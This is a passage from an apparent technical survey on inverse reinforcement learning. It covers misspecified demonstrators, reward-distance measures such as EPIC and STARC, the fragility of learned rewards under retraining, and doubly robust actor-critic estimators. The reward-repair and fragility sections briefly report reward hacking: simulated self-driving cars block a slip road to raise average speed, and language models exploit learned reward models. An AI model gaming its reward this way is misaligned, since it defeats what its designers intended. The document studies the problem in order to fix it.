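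*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining demonstrations with other data, as earlier work did with people's comparisons in Atari games. Stating a preference is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that people report what they want reasonably well. But someone who presses the wrong button out of habit may still correctly say which result they prefer, so when two sources have different errors, each can be used to correct the other.

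Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments and represented the planner as a neural network. One version of their method has two steps:

1. Train the network on tasks where the person's reward is known, so that it predicts the person's policy from the reward and the environment.
2. Keep the network fixed and adjust the reward in each new task until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

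The other version has no known rewards, so it pushes the planner towards optimal behaviour. They tested both on simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, impatient or wrong about risks. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with an approximate neural one. The network design dates from 2016, so a better planner could change this result. They recommended combining what psychologists know about biases with some flexibility to learn the rest.

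When the bias is known, a biased person's behavior can even reveal more about the reward than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the two rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so their choice shows which one is larger.

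### False beliefs

A person can also plan well from false beliefs about where actions lead. Rawat and Rust define both IRL and dynamic discrete choice in terms of people who maximise expected reward given their beliefs, so their choices reflect both their preferences and their beliefs.

In the two-state world, suppose the reward is R in B and 0 in A, and the demonstrator believes that each button has the opposite of its usual effect with probability q. At temperature 1, the log-odds of pressing the button that usually leads to B are 0.9(1 − 2q)R. An observer can therefore infer only the product (1 − 2q)R from behaviour. Someone with correct beliefs and R = 1 acts exactly like someone with R = 2 who believes that the buttons have the opposite effect a quarter of the time. Both act exactly like someone with R = −1 who is certain that the buttons are swapped, and who therefore keeps heading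 for B despite wanting to be in A.

Shah and colleagues' overconfident agents show the same problem on a grid. They take the shortest path past a dangerous area because they underestimate the chance of slipping into it. An observer who assumes the agents' beliefs are correct will conclude that slipping in carries only a small penalty.

Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the frequencies in the data, which fixes q but may be false. A survey of people's expectations could provide q instead, and the choices would then determine R. If the observer knows R from another source, the same equation gives q. Watching the demonstrator in a second environment may not help, because its beliefs there are also unknown. It does help if the demonstrator can see where each button leads. Rawat and Rust also point out that some predictions need no assumption of rationality if past data contain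 enough variation in the conditions of interest. For instance, if Denmark had often changed its car tax, economists could predict the effect of another change without deciding whether buyers had misjudged the cost of owning a car.

### When the learner's dynamics differ

A related error occurs when the learner fits the reward using dynamics that differ from the demonstrator's. Suppose the buttons are reliable for the demonstrator, who spends 71% of its time in B after the first step. The learner runs maximum-entropy IRL in a simulator where the buttons slip 20% of the time. To match that 71%, a policy in the simulator must press the button for B 85% of the time, which requires a reward of about 3.2 in B instead of 1. If the simulated buttons slip 30% of the time, no policy can reach B more than 70% of the time, so no reward fits and the estimate grows without limit.

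A learner that knows both sets of dynamics can avoid this by fitting the reward under the demonstrator's dynamics and planning under its own. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano et al., 2021) presents an algorithm for learners that don't know both. It trains the learner's policy against an opponent that takes over some of its actions, which makes the policy less dependent on one set of dynamics. This can limit the damage from a mismatch, but it does not reveal the demonstrator's dynamics or make the reward identifiable.

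### Nearly optimal demonstrators

Some transfer guarantees still hold when the demonstrator is described wrongly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their results extend to imperfect demonstrators if the bound includes an extra term for the demonstrators' suboptimality. Villin and colleagues extend their own guarantees in the same way, for example to cases where the learner assumes the wrong temperature for the demonstrator. The extra error in their bounds is proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

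Suboptimality here is measured by the score at the temperature the learner assumes. Suppose the learner assumes a temperature of 1 in the two-state world. A demonstrator with temperature 0.5 then behaves like the earlier learner that doubled the reward in B, and has a suboptimality of only 0.06. A demonstrator with temperature 1 who wants to be in B but believes the buttons are swapped behaves like the clone after the swap, and has a suboptimality of 0.38. The guarantee still holds for the second demonstrator, but it is much weaker.

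These results limit the size of the reward, so they do not contradict the theorems on misspecification. In the course example, if no bonus can exceed 100, an error of 0.01 in the discount changes the value of the course by at most 1. The learner must also have the right dynamics for each source environment, and Villin and colleagues' version requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Even then, a small shortfall can become a large error in a new environment if the source environments reveal little about the part of the reward that matters there. More demonstrations of the same mistakes do not remove this error.

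## Tests of learned rewards

A learned reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong, so researchers need other ways to test it. They can compare it with the true reward, or train a new policy on it and score that policy under the true reward. Both tests require knowing the true reward, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

Training a new policy on the learned reward can mislead, although it seems the more direct test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that a good reward fails this test if the training algorithm cannot optimise it, and a bad reward passes if its flaws don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user likes the park best, then the library, then the station, but the learned reward puts the station second. An agent with this reward correctly goes to the park, but if the park closes, it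 goes to the station instead of the library.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two rewards in a way that ignores shaping and scaling:

1. Put each reward into a standard form, C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, U, Y) − r(s, U, Y) − γr(X, U, Y)]. Here X and Y are random states from the same distribution, and U is a random action.
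2. Choose a distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over it.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. It runs from 0 to 1.

Shaping a reward with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term of the standard form and subtracts the same amount from the average, so the two changes cancel. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not change the correlation. EPIC is therefore unaffected by potential shaping, constants and positive scaling.

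In the two-state world, the standard form of the true reward is 0.45 for any transition into B and −0.45 for any transition into A. If the learner attached the advantage to transitions, it has the same standard form, so its distance from the true reward is 0. If the learner attached the advantage to the buttons, its standard form is 0.45 for the demonstrator's usual button and −0.45 for the other, and the distance depends on the coverage distribution. In the source, the usual button always leads to B, so a tester who includes only source transitions gets a distance of 0, even though this reward fails when the buttons swap. A tester who gives equal weight to every combination of state, button and next state gets 0.71.

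The choice of coverage also matters for EPIC's guarantee. Let D be the distance between the true reward r and the learned one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

16 K ‖r‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that matter: at no step may an optimal policy for either reward make a transition more than K times as likely as it is in that distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics for which such a K exists. With source transitions only, no K is large enough for the swapped buttons.

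With equal weight on all eight combinations, K is at most 8 and the bound is about 900 times the distance. Policies in the two-state world differ in value by at most 9, averaged over the two starting states, so the bound is uninformative unless the correlation exceeds 0.9998. EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards with little computation than for certifying any one of them.

A neural network normally learns reward values only for transitions like those in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's broad coverage is a drawback because EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside that data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a variant, DARD, that uses the environment's dynamics to compute the standard form.

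### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the dynamics, but they get stronger guarantees. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. Each one puts both rewards into a standard form, divides them by their size and measures how far apart they are. A convenient standard form is

c(r)(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of any fixed policy under r, such as pressing buttons at random. This is the advantage of each action over the fixed policy. It removes both potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states. Dividing by the size then removes positive scaling.

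A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment. In the two-state world, the advantage attached to buttons is at distance zero from the true reward under the source wiring and at the maximum distance after the swap. A test of transfer should therefore use the target's dynamics to calculate the distance, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. A distance of zero in the source is no evidence of transfer, since even the log-policy achieves it.

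The guarantee covers any two policies, including ones that training has only partly optimised. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

U × (best value − worst value) × distance

under the true reward, for some constant U. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. Whenever the distance is large, some switch that the learned reward approves of does real damage. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

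EPIC has no lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no measure could have one that holds in every environment. For example, if actions don't affect what happens next, all policies may be equally good however bad the reward is. STARC has a lower bound because it is computed separately for each environment.

Skalse and colleagues also criticise EPIC's upper bound because it compares the regret with the size of the reward rather than with how much the agent could have gained or lost. Suppose the buttons in the two-state world work only 51% of the time. The best and worst policies then differ in return by just 0.18, so a guarantee that the regret is below 0.2 rules out no policy.

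Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a STARC distance with the same kind of normalisation. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, when the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, when the correct distance is 2. The estimates ranked the four rewards compared with the true one in the expected order, but an error of 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 2 is far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

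### Low error on the data, high regret

A tester who doesn't know the true reward everywhere can measure the learned reward's error on held-out data, but Skalse and colleagues explain why this is not enough. Low error shows only that the reward is accurate for similar data, and optimising the reward changes which states and actions the agent encounters.

Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world has a temperature of 0.1, so it almost never presses the wrong button. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 3 instead of 0 for pressing "stay" in A. The demonstrator presses "stay" there in only about six of every million steps, so the average error on its data is 0.00002 per step. But an agent that optimises this reward goes to A and stays there forever, which loses 9, the most that any policy can lose.

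The average error is the size of the mistake multiplied by how often the transition occurs in the data, but the regret doesn't depend on that frequency. A mistake on a rare enough transition will therefore pass a tester's limit on the average error, however strict the limit is. If the data came from random presses instead, the average error would be 0.75 and the mistake would be obvious. EPIC's bound has the same weakness, since K would have to be at least 160,000 for the demonstrator's data.

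Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind, called Mirage, for the maze in which AIRL had its best-known success. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They did the same for four learned rewards, then trained new policies on all of them, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns are averages over nine training runs, under the true reward:

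| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
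| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage looks perfect on expert data, and on random data it looks better than either of the rewards that worked. The problem shows up only on the mixture, because trajectories there often get round the wall and then stray from the goal.

The AIRL results are more worrying, because nobody designed those rewards to fail. The policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished rewards failed, even in the same maze. Fu and colleagues had reported that policies trained on a state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward when the wall moved. Their success therefore seems to depend on details of the implementation or the training run.

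### Training a new policy from scratch

Rewards learned from preferences, where a labeller says which of two clips of behaviour is better, can also fail to train a second policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulated labellers that sometimes make mistakes. A first agent produces clips, the labeller compares pairs of them, a neural network fits a reward to the comparisons, and the agent trains on that reward before producing more clips. At the end, the experimenters freeze the reward, train a new agent on it from random initial settings, and score both agents under the true reward.

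In one experiment with the simulated robot Half-Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons. Its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training improved the first agent's score but lowered the new agents' scores.

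They suggest that the cause is the data. An agent that trains for longer soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running, and the comparisons contain little about how to get from bad running to good. The first agent learned to run well under earlier versions of the reward. A new agent starts out running badly, and the final reward guides it poorly at that stage.

The other experiment shows a different cause of failure. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent should stay inside. The first agents mostly did, so the labeller saw few clips from outside, and the reward network's values there were largely arbitrary. In some runs, the network gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. Some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and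 colleagues calculated each new agent's soft-optimal policy directly, so poor training cannot explain these failures.

Averaging the rewards of five networks removed the problem, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first one. The networks give different rewards to cells they have no data on, so their average is less likely to be very high there. Averaging made little difference to the first agents, so testing only those agents would have shown little benefit.

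In a smaller grid, however, training the first agent for longer did not harm the new agents, even though the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew. McKinney and colleagues also cite work on language models, where the reward is learned from people's preferences between texts. One team found that a language model can learn to exploit such a reward, and another found that the reward predicted people's preferences less accurately for texts it scored higher.

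Rewards from IRL might do worse on this test because demonstrations usually carry less information about the reward than comparisons do. The AIRL results in the maze are consistent with this. But "f-IRL: Inverse Reinforcement Learning via State Marginal Matching" reports the same kind of test on f-IRL's rewards, and the new policies matched the demonstrator.

### A reward that survived retraining

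Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, got better results by starting from a human-written reward. Such rewards often have loopholes. In their traffic simulation, the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and self-driving cars maximise it by blocking the slip road so that nobody else can join the motorway.

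The method trains a policy on the written reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a safer reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. It then repeats these steps with the corrected reward. Because many corrections would explain the same preferences, the method penalises changing the rewards of behaviour that the written reward already ranked correctly. It also penalises raising the reward of the preferred behaviour when lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour would be enough. This second penalty may also help with new policies, since a correction that mostly lowers rewards is less likely to create a falsely high one.

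Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, using three random seeds. All three rewards produced near-optimal policies. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the insulin reward is safe to optimise only up to a point. A more capable training algorithm might reach that point sooner, and a user without the true reward might not notice. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so feedback from real people could give worse results.

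### Rewards built for new tasks

Some methods use demonstrations of several tasks to learn a reward that works in another task. TraIRL (Gui and Doshi, 2025) maps states from different environments into a shared abstract description and defines the reward on that description. It assumes that the goal stays the same while the dynamics change. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) extends the idea to target tasks whose dynamics and goal each appear in the demonstrations, but not together. For example, the demonstrations might show a robot running on its front leg alone and walking on both legs, while the target task is to walk on the front leg alone.

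ConTraIRL trains two neural networks, each of which turns a state into a short vector. One vector should reflect only the dynamics and the other only the goal. Training pulls together the dynamics vectors of states that share dynamics but have different goals, and the goal vectors of states that share a goal but have different dynamics. The reward for a state measures how similar its dynamics vector is to the average from demonstrations with the same dynamics, and how similar its goal vector is to the average from demonstrations with the same goal, both at the same phase of the task. For a new pairing of dynamics and goal, the two averages can come from different demonstrations.

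Gui and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with different working joints and different directions or speeds of movement. They also tested it on a robot arm that feeds, gives a drink to or scratches a person while avoiding a pillar. SFM and PCIL are imitation methods, and SFM doesn't learn a reward at all. The scores for the four robots are fractions of the demonstrator's return:

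| Method | New pairing, four robots | New dynamics, same goal | New pairing, robot arm (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93–0.97 | 0.97 | 62% |
| PCIL | 0.88–0.92 | not tested | 25% |
| SFM | 0.88–0.90 | not tested | 31% |
| TraIRL | 0.50–0.57 | 0.96–0.98 | 4% |

TraIRL performs well on the changes it was designed for but poorly when the goal also changes. On the four robots, SFM comes close to ConTraIRL without learning a reward, so those results are weak evidence that learning one helps. ConTraIRL's advantage is clearer on the robot arm.

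By default, all the methods also received 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in each target. On Half-Cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 with 10% of the states, 0.27 with 5%, and 0.04 with none. No other method scored above 0.06 without target states. ConTraIRL also needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase. It trains the target policy alongside the reward, so its scores don't show whether the finished reward could train another policy.

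Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, study a different problem. The learner gets a few demonstrations of a new task, many demonstrations of related tasks, and the chance to practise the new task itself. The start states and layouts vary, so the few demonstrations cover only some of the situations that the learner will meet. Their method, MPG, uses the reward

d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)].

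The first part, d, comes from a classifier that uses a demonstration to predict whether an action belongs to the same task. The classifier learns from all the tasks and also learns to reject the current policy's behaviour. The second part rewards the agent for getting closer to states that the demonstrator visited, and p(s) estimates how many steps away those states are.

For a fixed p, this second part is almost potential shaping. With −p as the potential, it equals a shaping term minus a small penalty, (1 − γ)p(s′), for being far from the demonstrator's states. It therefore mainly makes the reward easier to learn from, and most of the information about the task has to come from the classifier.

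Liu and Zhang compared MPG with nine other methods on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. The next best method, a form of behavioural cloning that also learned from the related tasks, averaged 40.7%, while GAIL averaged 35.9% and a multi-task version of AIRL 26.1%. With so few demonstrations, most of the methods that learned a reward did worse than behavioural cloning, even though they could practise the new task, unlike the cloned policies.

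MPG keeps updating its reward while the policy trains, so the classifier can correct a falsely high reward once the policy starts to exploit it. DVD, another method in the comparison, trains a similar classifier on the demonstrations alone and then leaves it fixed. DVD succeeded 14.6% of the time, and Liu and Zhang attribute this low rate to policies exploiting the fixed reward.

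## Doubly robust actor-critic methods and their reward model

Some reinforcement learning algorithms fit a reward model even though they observe every reward, then use the observed rewards to correct the model's errors. The idea comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a new policy using records from another policy, called the logging policy. A hospital might use off-policy evaluation to judge a new treatment rule before any doctor follows it.

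### A model, a weight and their combination

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common approaches to estimating a new policy's value. One is to fit a model of the rewards and dynamics and compute the policy's value in that model. This estimate has low variance, but it is biased if the model can't represent the true rewards and dynamics, and the size of the bias is generally hard to determine from the data.

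The other approach is to reweight the recorded rewards. Each record gets an importance weight

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s),

so actions that the new policy takes more often count for more. With the right weights this estimate is unbiased, but it can vary enormously.

For a decision with only one step, the doubly robust estimate averages the following quantity over the records:

V̂(s) + ρ (r − R̂(s, a)).

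Here R̂ is the reward model, r is the observed reward, and V̂(s) is the average of R̂(s, a) over the new policy's actions.

Suppose the new policy always takes an action whose true reward is 1, and the reward model predicts 0.6 for it. The logging policy takes this action a quarter of the time, so the weight is 4 on those records and 0 on the rest. The correction is 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6 on a quarter of the records and 0 on the others. The average correction is 0.4, which raises the estimate from 0.6 to 1.

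If the reward model is right, r − R̂ is zero whenever the weight is nonzero, so a wrong weight does no harm. The table shows what happens if the analyst thinks the logging policy takes the action half the time and so uses a weight of 2.

| Model's prediction | Weight | Model alone | Weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 (right) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (right) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

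When both are wrong, the remaining error of 0.2 is the product of the model's error, 0.4, and the weight's relative error, 0.5.

The model reduces variance even when the weights are exactly right. Weighting alone gives 4 on a quarter of the records and 0 on the others, a standard deviation of 1.73. The combination gives 2.2 or 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.69, so it needs about a sixth as many records for the same precision. Jiang and Li assume a known logging policy and use the model only to reduce variance. They explain that the name "doubly robust" comes from cases where the analyst must also estimate the weights, and the result is consistent if either the model or the weights are estimated consistently.

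*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the exact guarantee treats the model and the weights as fixed, but a model fitted to finite data is never exactly right, even if its form is correct. Analysts should also fit the model on separate records from those they use for the correction. Jiang and Li do this by splitting the data, swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

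### Many steps

For a longer task, Jiang and Li apply the one-step formula at every step, working back from the end:

V_DR(s_t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [r_t + γV_DR(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)].

Q̂ comes from the fitted model, V̂ is its average over the new policy's actions, and V_DR is zero after the last step.

In a two-step run of the two-state world that starts in A, the best policy presses "go" and then "stay", and is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A model with the right dynamics but a reward of 0.6 in B gives it a value of 0.54. If the logging policy presses at random, a quarter of the recorded trajectories contain both of the best policy's presses. The formula gives 1.98 for these trajectories and 0.54 for the rest. The average is 0.9, the true value, so the observed rewards have corrected the model's estimate.

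With the right model, every trajectory would give exactly 0.9 because the two-state world is deterministic. Jiang and Li show that, in general, a perfect Q̂ removes only the variance from the logging policy's choice of actions, while random rewards and transitions still add variance. They also prove that without further knowledge of the environment, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance.

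One of their experiments resembles learning with an unreliable reward. They built a simulator from a charity's records of its contacts with possible donors, then fitted a model that had almost perfect dynamics but a poor reward function. A variant of the doubly robust estimator that relies on the fitted dynamics was more accurate than either the model or importance weighting alone in every setting. In a simulated sailing task, the standard doubly robust estimator had less of an advantage, and a form of importance weighting matched it in two of four settings.

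Long tasks remain difficult because the formula multiplies the weights from each step. After ten random presses in the two-state world, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the best policy at every step, and its weight is 1,024. Later estimators replace the product with a density ratio, which is how often the new policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the data. If the data cover all four state-button pairs equally and the best policy starts in A or B with equal chance, the largest ratio is 3.8, however long the task lasts. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines this ratio with a value estimate and needs only one of them to be accurate. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) uses the same protection against an error in one estimate when the new policy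 and the policy that produced the data visit quite different states.

### The actor-critic of Islam and colleagues

An off-policy actor-critic algorithm has to evaluate a new policy after every update, using a buffer of transitions that older policies produced. Islam, Arnob and colleagues (2019) proposed doubly robust estimation for this in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, and added it to three continuous control algorithms, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. Standard DDPG fits its critic Q(s, a) to the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the current policy's action in the next state.

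Their version repeats five steps:

1. Act with the current policy and store each transition with its observed reward.
2. Fit a reward network R̂ to the observed rewards by minimising (R̂(s, a) − r)².
3. Fit an auxiliary Q̂ with the predicted rewards, by minimising (R̂(s, a) + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)) − Q̂(s, a))². The same network also outputs V̂.
4. Fit the main critic Q to the target Q̂(s, π(s)) + [r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − V̂(s)].
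5. Adjust the policy so that the main critic gives its actions higher values.

The reward network and auxiliary values are trained on different random samples of the buffer than the main critic and policy. This follows Jiang and Li's advice on independence. The auxiliary network has the highest learning rate, followed by the critic and then the policy.

The reward network comes from *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018), which used it for the simpler purpose of handling noisy rewards. The method trains the critic on the network's prediction instead of the observed reward, which averages out much of the noise. Across four simulated robots with ten runs each, this improved scores by 176% on average at the highest level of Gaussian noise, but lowered them by 8% without noise.

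Islam and colleagues tested their method on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper), with three random seeds each. With exact rewards, the new critic improved on some of the plain algorithms, made no difference to SAC or TD3 on Hopper, and did worse than plain SAC on HalfCheetah. When they added Gaussian noise to the rewards, at levels of 0.5 and 1.0, they report that their version did significantly better on most tasks. Three seeds are few for algorithms whose results vary this much between runs. The comparison also leaves out Romoff and colleagues' method, so it can't show whether the doubly robust formula improves on using the reward network alone.

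### What the critic's target does

The target in step 4 has no importance weight, which is not in itself a mistake. The ordinary target doesn't need one, because Q(s, a) is the value of taking the recorded action, however probable that action was, and the next action comes from the current policy. But without a weight, the formula has only one fitted model and no protection against errors in that model.

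The model terms may also have no effect. In Jiang and Li's estimator, V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. DDPG and TD3 learn policies that always take the same action in a given state, so this average is simply Q̂(s, π(s)). The two model terms in the target then cancel:

Q̂(s, π(s)) + r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q̂(s, π(s)) = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

This is the ordinary target, and the reward network does not affect the critic or the policy. SAC samples actions from its policy, so Q̂ for one action can differ from V̂, but the difference averages to zero and only adds noise.

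In practice V̂ could differ from Q̂(s, π(s)), because it is a separate network output and the loss in step 3 trains only Q̂. The main critic then learns as if every step in state s gave an extra reward of Q̂(s, π(s)) − V̂(s). In the two-state world, if V̂ is right in B but 2 too low in A, each step in A seems to give a reward of 2 and each step in B gives 1, so the policy goes to A. This error occurs even though the observed rewards are all correct, whereas accurate rewards and weights would remove it in the doubly robust estimator.

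So the name "doubly robust" reflects where the formula came from, and the formula doesn't have the guarantee the name suggests. The formula also doesn't explain the gains under noise, since the noisy reward r enters the target at full weight. The gains might come from errors in V̂, other implementation details or chance. Islam and colleagues say the method still needs a theoretical analysis of its bias and variance.

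The target r + γV_DR(s′) would have both protections. Here V_DR(s′) comes from Jiang and Li's recursion, so it includes a weight for the next recorded action. But this target would bring back the problem of multiplying weights over many steps.

### DR-Off-PAC

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, apply the idea to the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise its value. Their algorithm, DR-Off-PAC, starts from a doubly robust estimate of the value itself. Writing ω for the density ratio, the estimate is the average of

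(1 − γ) Q̂(s₀, a₀) + ω̂(s, a) [r + γQ̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a)],

where s₀ is a starting state, (s, a, r, s′) is a recorded transition, and the current policy chooses a₀ and a′.

The correct estimate for the best policy in the two-state world is 0.95 on this scale. If Q̂ is zero everywhere but the ratios are correct, the first term is zero and the second averages ¼ × 3.8 × 1 = 0.95, because "stay" in B is the only rewarded pair the policy uses. If Q̂ is correct, the bracket is zero and the first term gives 0.95 whatever the ratios are.

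Differentiating this estimate with respect to the policy's parameters gives the gradient. It requires four fitted functions: Q, ω and the derivative of each, which shows how it changes as the policy changes. Differentiating Bellman's equation gives a similar equation for the derivative of Q, so a critic can learn it in much the same way as Q. Xu and colleagues prove that the bias of the gradient is a sum of products of errors, and that it disappears if any one of three pairs is right:

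- Q and its derivative
- ω and its derivative
- Q and ω

Getting an arbitrary two right isn't enough. If only the two derivatives are right, for example, the errors in Q and ω still multiply.

An unbiased gradient formula doesn't guarantee that the whole algorithm works, since the critics are still learning while the policy changes. DR-Off-PAC updates all of them together, one step at a time. Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates with N transitions each, the expected size of the true gradient is at most of the order of

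1/√T + 1/√N + ε_ω ε_dQ + ε_dω ε_Q + ε_ω ε_Q.

Each ε is the error that remains in one of the four functions after the best possible fit, where dQ and dω denote the derivatives. More data and more updates shrink the first two terms, and the others are small if one of the three pairs can be fitted well. A second theorem bounds the distance from the best policy in the same way, with an added term for the limits of the policy class. The theorems assume that the critics are linear in fixed features and that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. Halving the allowed error can require 16 times as many transitions.

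Xu and colleagues ran a small experiment on a problem with seven states and two actions, and averaged the results over 20 runs. When they gave full features to only one of the three pairs and made the other two critics constant, the algorithm still reached the same policy as when all four critics had full features. This supports the theory but is weak evidence about neural-network critics.

### Other doubly robust gradients

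Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients*, had already found the same three-way protection for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. The squared error of their gradient scales as H⁴/n for n trajectories, while the error of gradients that multiply importance weights can grow exponentially with H. They also point out a bias in algorithms such as DDPG, which average over the states in the buffer without accounting for how often the current policy would visit them. The bias is harmless if the policy can choose its action in each state independently. Otherwise, training has to trade off performance between states, and it may give too much weight to states the policy would rarely visit.

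This criticism also applies to a more recent method. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, add a correction to the critic that is larger for actions with a low probability in the buffer. They prove that the gradient is consistent if either the critic or those probabilities are right, and their algorithm records the probabilities as it acts rather than estimating them. But the gradient is still an average over the buffer's states. The derivation also treats the value of the next state as known, although in practice the critic supplies it. In tests on five simulated robots with five seeds each, adding the correction to an existing algorithm generally improved its scores. On Hopper, it brought the estimated gradient closer to one computed from long simulated runs at all six stages of training checked.

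When the policy generates its own data, the weights all equal 1 and cause no problems, and a wrong critic adds variance but no bias. Huang and Jiang (2019), in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*, derive a gradient for this case by applying Jiang and Li's estimator to two almost identical policies and dividing the difference in value by the change in the parameters. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, use what amounts to a special case of this gradient to train language models on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. With 100 policy updates, their method was competitive with a standard one that has no critic. It saved updates, but they had first trained the critic on about 8.2 million recorded answers.

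### Where else the reward model could come from

All these methods use observed rewards. Islam and colleagues end by asking how else one might predict rewards, and whether their reward network overfits. Their network can only learn from recorded rewards, which many datasets don't contain. For example, a log of a driver's trips includes the roads and turns but not how much the driver liked them.

IRL is an obvious candidate here because it needs only states, actions and next states. The ambiguity of the learned reward also matters less than under new dynamics. If the buffer comes from the same environment as the demonstrations and the demonstrator is soft-optimal, even the log-policy is a good enough reward to optimise.

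Estimation error is harder to deal with, because a doubly robust method uses the observed reward both to train the reward model and to correct that model's mistakes. IRL can learn a reward model without observed rewards, but it can't supply the correction. In the one-step example, an analyst without recorded rewards would have to substitute the predicted 0.6 for r. The correction would then be 4 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0, and the estimate would stay at 0.6 even with perfect weights. DR-Off-PAC would likewise move towards the best policy for the learned reward, whether or not that reward was accurate. Any correction has to use other information in the records, and recent estimators for unobserved rewards use the demonstrator's choice of actions.

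## Correcting for reward error when no rewards are observed

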